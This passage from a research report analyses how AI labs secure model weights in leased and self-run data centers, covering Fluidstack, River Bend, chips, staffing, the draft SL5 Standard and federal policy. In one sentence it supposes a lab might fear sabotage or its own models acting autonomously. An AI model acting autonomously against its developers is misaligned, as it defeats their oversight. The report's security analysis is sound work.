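OpenAI's plans are harder to establish because most recent coverage, including Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, focuses on Anthropic. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, writes that OpenAI is pursuing a similar strategy of renting powered buildings directly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also agreed with Broadcom on 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. Those chips could give OpenAI more influence over security features than a better lease would, even if Oracle or another company ran them.

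SpaceX now includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, and owns the Nvidia chips that it rents to Anthropic. Google and Meta have long run their own data centers. In the table below, italics mark inferences.

| Site | Land and building | Chips | Design | Daily operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at River Bend | Hut 8 owns, Fluidstack leases | Big Sky owns, Anthropic leases | Built to Anthropic's specifications | *Fluidstack* |
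| OpenAI at Abilene | Lancium owns the land, Crusoe and its partners the buildings | *Oracle* | Crusoe; OpenAI's part not established | Crusoe runs the campus, *Oracle runs the machines* |
| SpaceX's Colossus | *SpaceX* | SpaceX | *SpaceX* | *SpaceX* |
| Google's and Meta's own sites | *Mostly the company itself* | *Mostly the company itself* | *Mostly the company itself* | *Mostly the company itself* |

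Google and Meta show that a lab can run its own data centers, though both also use outside operators for some of their computing. Fluidstack names both, along with Anthropic, as companies it works with in a job advertisement for a *Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer*. Meta also rents servers from CoreWeave. No public test compares the security of Google's or Meta's own sites with that of a partner's, so their example does not show that a lab's weights are safer in its own data centers.

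### Cost, speed and capacity

Anthropic gave commercial reasons for the Fluidstack deal when it announced it. It said it wanted data centers that ran its work efficiently, and that it chose Fluidstack because Fluidstack could deliver gigawatts of power quickly. Anthropic did not mention protecting model weights, though it may have had security reasons that it kept private.

The savings could be very large. The Financial Times estimates that about 4.5 gigawatts of leased TPUs will cost Anthropic roughly $7 billion a year per gigawatt. The investment bank Evercore ISI estimates that SpaceX charges about $30 billion, which includes the building and electricity. 22V Research puts the rent for a powered building at about $2 billion a year per gigawatt, so the chips and building together would cost about $9 billion, before electricity and staff.

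By this rough estimate, each month of delay in opening River Bend's 245 megawatts could cost Anthropic more than $400 million if it had to rent the same capacity from SpaceX. Vaughan says Anthropic pressures its partners because it could profit from every server it plugs in sooner. A security manager who wanted another month to search the building for hidden devices would have to justify the cost of the delay.

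Anthropic also wants to depend less on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a rival, and it has struggled to get enough capacity from them, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic, in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, warned that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own and that they might cut off its computing or raise the price. Habryka's worry that they might steal the weights follows from the same conflict of interest, but Anthropic did not cite it as a reason for building its own data centers.

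### The rentals continue

The new sites add to Anthropic's cloud rentals and will not replace most of them soon. Anthropic must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $31.4 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, however much it uses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that all of Anthropic's cloud agreements total around $450 billion. Its data center commitments came to $895.4 billion in November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Around half of that therefore appears to be for ordinary cloud rental, though the two totals come from different reports and may not count the same contracts.

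In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years to rent 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia, at a site Microsoft had considered and turned down, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. Anthropic also signed the $35 billion deal with Lambda.

The largest new rental is from another AI developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed between May and October to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. The capacity includes Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to Forkast. If Anthropic keeps its weights there, they are in a direct competitor's building, and there is no public information on what prevents SpaceX's staff from reaching them. The arrangement may be temporary. *Anthropic,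 Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that either company can end it with 90 days' notice, and an investor briefed on Goldman Sachs' forecast said the bank expected Anthropic to start reducing the rental in the second half of 2027.

Moving some of Anthropic's work to a safer site does little to protect a model that also runs at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. It could do much more to protect unreleased models if Anthropic kept them only at its own sites.

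### Walls, doors and guards

A lab that orders a new building can include shielded rooms, interlocking doors and separate cable routes in the plans. To add these to a working cloud data center, the operator would have to empty a hall and rebuild it.

Anthropic has this opportunity at River Bend but may not have used it. By October 2026, Hut 8 had put up the building's steel frame, and Anthropic had not yet focused on physical security for its prototype isolated environments. Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, told the Financial Times that mining cryptocurrency had taught the company which overdesigned parts of a conventional data center could be simpler. He may not have been thinking of security, but a building that met the SL5 Standard would be more complicated than a conventional one.

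The lab also gains more control over entry if it leases a site directly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease between Anthropic and TeraWulf, another former cryptocurrency miner, for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus. A direct lease lets the tenant negotiate the rules for guards and gates with the company that employs the guards, which Anthropic may be unable to do with Hut 8 in Texas.

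If Anthropic ran a site itself, nobody at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could authorize a visit to its servers, so Habryka's scenario of a dishonest executive at the host would not apply there. Handing the operation to Fluidstack provides part of this protection. Fluidstack sells computing and does not compete with Claude, so its executives have less reason to want the weights. They could still take a bribe, and Fluidstack's engineers may work on Google's or Meta's projects next.

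Google also remains involved at River Bend because it guarantees Fluidstack's lease. A guarantor may negotiate the right to take over a building if the tenant stops paying. It is unclear whether Google negotiated that right, but if it did, Fluidstack's bankruptcy could put Google, a competitor of Anthropic, in charge of the site.

### Firmware, logins and logs

A lab that ran the machines itself could keep the BMC passwords, approve every firmware update and store the logs where no outside operator could alter them. This would prevent an outside operator's employee from stealing encryption keys by altering the firmware, but one of the lab's own employees could still do it.

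Whether a lab would be safer running its own data center than using a Fluidstack site depends on the contract. In *Security built for high-stakes AI*, Fluidstack describes its standard service as "single-tenant by default", with separate hardware, networks and storage for each customer. Fluidstack's own engineers maintain and monitor the cluster. The company records their activity and encrypts the drives and traffic. Anthropic may have negotiated a different service for sites built to its specifications.

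On those standard terms, moving from Amazon to Fluidstack could weaken one important barrier, because Fluidstack's staff can log in, while Nitro is meant to stop Amazon's staff from doing so. Fluidstack promises to restrict its engineers' logins and record what they do, which helps to identify a thief but may not prevent the theft. Anthropic could add its own barriers, such as trusted execution environments, but it would need accelerators that support them, and the TPUs planned for River Bend may not.

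Logs are useful only if someone reads them. The State Department noticed the 2023 theft of its email before Microsoft did, so a customer with good logs and a capable team can catch an intrusion that its provider has missed. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and could hire such a team, but Microsoft would still see attacks on many thousands of other customers and could learn from them.

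Like OpenAI, Anthropic has software that spans several providers, distributing work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. If that software can start jobs at every site, new data centers would not be safe from an intruder who took it over.

### Who does the repairs?

A lab that employs its own technicians can decide how to vet them and can dismiss those who break the rules, but it also has to recruit them. Anthropic expected about 800 permanent jobs at its first sites with Fluidstack. Filling them all with its own employees would increase its September workforce by about 15 percent, and many of the new employees would need regular access to rooms containing the weights.

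Fluidstack has the same problem on a larger scale. In its advertisement for a physical security engineer, it calls its team small and says it plans to deploy 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 10 gigawatts in 2027. In another, for a *Security Lead, Data Centers*, it seeks someone to lead the design of physical and digital security across its sites. In a third, it asks for experience building a security program from an early stage and managing outside guard companies, which suggests that at least some of its guards will be contractors. Job advertisements are weak evidence of how secure a company is, since every operator has to hire. But tenfold growth in a year would make it hard to screen people as slowly and thoroughly as the SL5 Standard requires.

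Fluidstack holds an ISO 27001 certificate and the more demanding type of SOC 2 report. It also offers customers the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The test listed on its security page was from October 2024, 13 months before the Anthropic deal, so it cannot have covered the new sites. The SL5 Standard acknowledges Jason Kichen, Fluidstack's head of security, as a contributor. Fluidstack therefore has a senior person who knows what protection against the most capable states would involve, but that does not show that any of its sites has such protection.

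### Chips and suppliers

A lab that owns its data center still has little control over the firmware inside its accelerators. Google and Broadcom develop the TPUs that Anthropic will lease, so Anthropic would have to trust their code and factories even if it employed every technician on the site. Google also competes with Anthropic, and this part of the conflict of interest would remain if Anthropic ran its own data centers.

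A lab can gain some influence over later chips by ordering early and in bulk. Anthropic has agreed to lease about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Broadcom in addition to the first 875,000, which should make it one of the few customers able to ask for changes. Google and Amazon have more influence because they can order their own engineers to make the changes.

Leased chips also create a security risk if the lab runs out of money. For a separate $63 billion purchase, Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for too little. The lenders evidently expect that someone might have to remove and sell the machines. The drives could still contain model weights, so Anthropic would need to keep the right to wipe or destroy the drives before anyone took the hardware away.

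### Which models would move?

A lab could divide its work by sensitivity, keeping unreleased models at a site it runs itself and released ones in the cloud. There would be plenty of work for such a site. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it has not announced plans to reserve any of the new sites for its most sensitive models.

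## Could a dedicated cluster meet the highest proposed security level?

No public evidence shows that any existing cluster meets the SL5 Standard, and a new one built with the accelerators documented so far could not meet all of it. A lab that kept its most sensitive models on a dedicated site would still get closer than one that used an ordinary cloud region. It could disconnect the network fairly quickly, but the walls, chips and staff vetting would take years and depend on other companies, and perhaps on the government.

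### Where the labs are now

Frontier labs are far from meeting the highest proposed level. In *Security*, a talk given on May 30, 2025, Thiergart estimated that most had almost finished SL2 and were moving toward SL3. She said a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while some labs were much lower. She also said that labs sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

This was one expert's guess, and she noted that no lab had published its level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she talks to the labs' security staff but also has a reason to draw attention to the gap. Her estimate is well over a year old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced stricter controls. RAND is similarly cautious in its 2026 report on protecting labs' research, writing that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels.

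### An example site

Suppose a lab rents an entire 300-megawatt site for training. A landlord owns and guards the building, which it finished in 2026 to ordinary commercial standards. An operator owns and runs the machines, which use Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The example site's size is realistic. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports estimates by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory of about 295 megawatts for OpenAI's Abilene site and 751 megawatts for Project Rainier's Indiana site. They estimate that the Indiana site has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. At the same ratio of processors to power, the example site would have about 190,000.

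The table groups the main requirements of the SL5 Standard by the obstacle to meeting them. The grouping and the results are inferences from the draft.

| Obstacle | Main demands | Result at the example site | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, on a dedicated site | No outside connection, a hardware egress limit, only signed code near the weights | Fails now, but could pass without rebuilding | Lab and operator |
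| Needs planning before construction | Continuous walls, interlocking doors, shielding, protected cable routes | Fails | Landlord for the building, operator for the racks |
| Needs better accelerators | Memory that the host can't read, protection against tampering, checks on the order of operations | Fails | Nvidia, at the request of the operator and the lab |
| May need government powers | Vetting that would catch a state's spies | Could pass on paper, but might not stop a state | All three employers and the government |

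Screening outside data for hidden attacks does not fit any of these rows, because it depends on research that nobody has finished.

### Disconnecting the network

The lab is the only customer on the example site, so it can disconnect the cluster as soon as its own staff can work without the connection. A cloud company can't do this to a region that thousands of customers use. The lab also knows what data should leave, which makes an egress limit easier to set. And because it has the whole building, it can put its weight enclave there without moving other customers out.

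The operator could not manage this site remotely from a central team, as companies that run many sites often do, because nobody could log in from outside. It would also have to do without an emergency internet connection like the one in Lambda's design, and without remote maintenance of any equipment connected to the protected network. If Amazon ran the site, each Nitro update would have to go through the staging area where the lab checks incoming data, rather than being sent out in the usual way. This would slow down urgent fixes but give the lab a chance to stop a malicious update.

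The lab could not serve customers from the site. This would matter little if the lab used the site only to train models, but a lot if it had planned to sell the capacity between training runs.

### What has to be in the blueprints

The landlord's building fails because its walls, doors and cable routes are built the wrong way. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the AI policy institute IAPS that draws on 21 experts, concludes that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, which is sometimes impossible. Thiergart and colleagues also want builders to plan the shielding before construction wherever feasible.

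They also recommend several layers of protection around a Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, so that guards can notice intruders before they reach the wall. This affects the choice of land, because such layers are hard to set up on a campus where another company's construction crews work next door, as in Abilene.

Shielding the racks would also be much harder than shielding a room with a few computers. According to Help Net Security, a rack of AI accelerators uses between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. If each rack used 100 kilowatts, the example site would have roughly 3,000 of them. Coolant pipes, power lines and network cables have to enter each rack, and every opening could let signals escape unless it is carefully designed and tested.

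The draft also leaves out some important details that an architect would need. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. A landlord who starts construction before they decide has to guess. A separate building would be safest but could waste a great deal of money if a locked room turned out to be enough.

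Thiergart and colleagues would apply fewer of the government's construction rules if the lab were worried only about theft of weights and keys, and more if it were also worried about sabotage, theft of research methods or its own models acting autonomously. They mainly have in mind a lab close to automating its research, which would probably worry about all of these.

### Who orders the chips?

Because Blackwell relies on the host processor, the example site fails to meet the highest level however well the landlord and operator do their work. Nvidia would have to change the chip before tapeout, when a chip maker sends its finished design to the factory. The necessary features take years to develop, so for a site opening in 2029, they probably need to be in accelerator designs that engineers are already working on.

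Thiergart and colleagues want purchase contracts to list the security features. In this example the operator, not the lab, signs the purchase contract, so the lab has to persuade the operator to ask for features that other customers may not want. At a site like River Bend, where an investment company owns the chips, the lab would also have to persuade the investor.

Chip factories are another weakness. The 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that most AI chip fabrication and packaging takes place in Taiwan, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. In her talk, Thiergart agreed that there is no time for this and argued for safeguards that assume some parts are untrustworthy. The US government's Trusted Foundry program vets chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only when working on government contracts.

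### Vetting enough people

The rule that two authorized people must always be present would require a large staff. The Abilene campus was designed with 32 halls for 1.2 gigawatts, so a site a quarter of that size might have eight. Keeping two people in each hall around the clock takes 2,688 hours of work a week, or at least 68 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness. If each hall is a separate Red Zone, all 68 would need the highest sensitivity level. The site would need more people at that level to escort the landlord's electricians and the chip maker's engineers.

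The operator, the landlord and the lab could each hire such people and run the checks the law allows. Those checks might still miss a spy if a foreign government had given him a convincing false history. Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways for the government to help: classified contracts that make staff eligible for official clearance, arrangements for sharing information about candidates, or a new law.

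The nuclear industry offers a precedent for such a law. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests that screening AI staff may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules.

Official clearances would be only a partial solution. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for AI companies. She also says that a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that some of them are irreplaceable. Technicians may be easier to clear than researchers, because an operator can recruit them locally with clearance in mind.

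### What the classified clouds have shown

The closest existing example is the group of isolated clouds that Amazon, Microsoft and other companies run for classified US government work. These clouds show that a commercial operator can run a cloud with government-grade security, but not yet that it can train a frontier model there.

Amazon has three kinds of government region, all physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud. According to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, AWS Top Secret holds highly classified data, AWS Secret holds other classified information, and GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work.

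#### Staff and accreditation

The government decides who can be trusted with its secrets. A government official accredits the rooms built to government rules for the most sensitive intelligence, and people need a government clearance to enter them unescorted. A presidential order also requires organizations that handle classified information to run programs to detect insider threats. The SL5 draft lets private companies decide whom to trust and whether to accredit a room.

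For the computers, the Defense Department uses Impact Level 6 (IL6), which the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned project page, describes as the department's standard for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base their complete standard on IL6 and add requirements to it. A region that meets IL6 would therefore satisfy much but not all of SL5.

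It is unclear how many people staff Amazon's classified regions or how they divide the work with government employees. But Amazon has experience recruiting and supervising technicians with security clearances, and a young operator such as Fluidstack would have to acquire that experience.

#### Scale

In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of additional computing capacity for the three kinds of region, with construction starting in 2026. Agencies will be able to train models there and run existing ones such as Claude, on Trainium and Nvidia chips, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing for US Government* (2025).

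The planned total is more than the estimated power of Rainier's Indiana site. But Amazon will divide it among three kinds of region, one of which is unclassified, and did not give a breakdown in its announcement. So the largest classified site could be much smaller than a frontier training cluster. The number of accelerators in the classified regions today is not public.

#### Why it may not carry over

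The government's method depends heavily on excluding people who might be dangerous. The SL5 Standard is meant to work even if one insider is a spy, so it also requires accelerators with built-in protections. Amazon plans to offer Trainium and Nvidia chips in its government regions too. Unless it uses special versions of these chips, those regions will have the same weakness as commercial ones if a cleared technician opens a server.

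A government agency that runs a finished model can approve its software once and leave it unchanged for months, while researchers training a new model keep changing their code. Agencies also often keep projects strictly separate, so that each employee knows only a small part of the work. Thiergart says this separation would reduce AI labs' productivity prohibitively, and that few of their engineers would agree to move to a remote data center.

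Classified status is no guarantee of safety either. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently break into high-security government systems.

### A smaller version that might work now

A lab might reach SL5 sooner for a finished model than for one in training. RAND claims that the inference data centers it proposed in August 2026 can be built today with proven technology. These centers would have limited connections, fixed software and strict entry controls, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

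RAND's claim seems to contradict Thiergart and colleagues, who find commercial accelerators inadequate. The difference may be partly that RAND's facility would run fixed software, which leaves fewer operations to check. RAND also wants purpose-built components whose designers can prove mathematically that they work correctly. But RAND says the next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim remains untested.

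The proposal would not help the example site, which exists to train models. If the lab discovered after training that a model was unusually dangerous, it could instead move the weights to a small secure facility and delete the other copies. IFP suggests pilot facilities partly for this purpose. The move would protect the model only from then on, since a spy might already have copied it from the training site.

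### What would it cost?

The only public cost estimate for full-scale SL5 sites is IFP's very rough figure of "tens of billions" of dollars for a national construction program. IFP doesn't state how many sites this would cover or how much of it would pay for security. Amazon's government plan would cost about $38 billion per gigawatt, so most of IFP's figure could be the cost of building a large AI data center rather than securing it.

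Construction delays may cost more than the concrete and steel for shielding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy research organization, estimates from a model that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its value. If the loss grows in proportion to size and time, three extra months of construction would cost the 300-megawatt example site about $375 million. A lab could avoid much of this loss by including the shielding in the first design, so that builders do not have to wait for changes.

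No lab has published a figure for lost productivity, though Anthropic is measuring it in its prototype isolated environments. Nvidia's figures for confidential computing exclude the time researchers lose waiting for someone to approve their code.

### Can the labs be ready by 2028 or 2029?

The SL5 Task Force's target is to switch SL5 on within six months, though the Institute for Security and Technology gives the target as three to six months. That might be enough time to disconnect a network and move staff to new procedures, but the lab would have to pay for the walls and chips years earlier, without knowing whether it will ever need them.

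The task force is already prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs, according to a profile of one of its engineers by MATS, an AI safety research program. Construction may not be the slowest part, since OpenAI was running workloads in Abilene less than a year after building work began. If a landlord received complete plans in 2027, it could plausibly finish a shielded building by 2029. The accelerators are less certain to be ready by then, because the task force can't set a chip maker's schedule.

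IFP doubts that companies will do enough alone and proposes a national sprint over two to three years. The government would first study whether an SL5 site is feasible, then build small pilots that run finished models, and finally build full-scale sites. It would own these sites and have private partners run them, as it does with some national laboratories. US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command would also test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't copy.

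Government ownership would fix several problems at the example site, because the government could set the rules for guards, arrange clearances and buy from vetted chip suppliers. But the lab would have to accept a landlord with great power over its business and a strong interest in its models, and IFP does not explain how the lab would protect its weights from the government.

#### The pressure of competition

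The main doubt about voluntary plans is that a lab that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that do not. IFP makes this argument, and adds that a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state planted a back door for use in a future war, it would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. Anthropic's current policy fits this pattern, because it recommends SL4 for the whole industry without promising to act alone.

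Thiergart proposes rewarding labs for better security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. The Carnegie Endowment's model suggests that exemptions would work better. In that model, the price of electricity matters much less than how soon a data center gets power, and a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American price for electricity to open a year earlier. A faster permit or grid connection could therefore make up for the months a lab spent on shielding.

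Some doubt that SL5 would work even if every lab adopted it, because they think no known set of measures would reliably protect the weights for two years from a state that treated them as one of its three highest priorities. Thiergart concedes that the effort is probably about three years late, but argues that even partial success would make an attack much more expensive. That would still matter against states that have other targets.

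### What the US government has done

The government has so far worked mainly on guidance. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson responded a year later with a draft written for NIST.

The guidance is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says it may later appear in government purchasing rules, as earlier NIST standards have. The alert also notes that the draft places more of the burden on operators than on tenants or model owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sell to the government, so they would have to take such rules seriously, but a landlord that only leases buildings to AI companies might never sign a contract containing them.

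Other federal rules deal with foreign influence. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), another law firm's guide, lists government reviews of foreign investment, Justice Department limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on chips. The Commerce Department can also restrict equipment from countries of concern, but PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* reported in mid-2026 that the department had not finalized any rules specifically for data centers.

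Some groups want the government to do more. ARI (2026), an advocacy organization, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, share more information with companies and fund security research. IAPS wants a standard that starts with today's best practices and becomes strict enough to stop state attackers. It also recommends new research programs on chip security and the supply chain.

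None of the federal measures described here funds an SL5 site or gives a lab new powers to vet its staff. The NIST draft also doesn't cover walls and doors, which the landlord of the next site has to decide on first.
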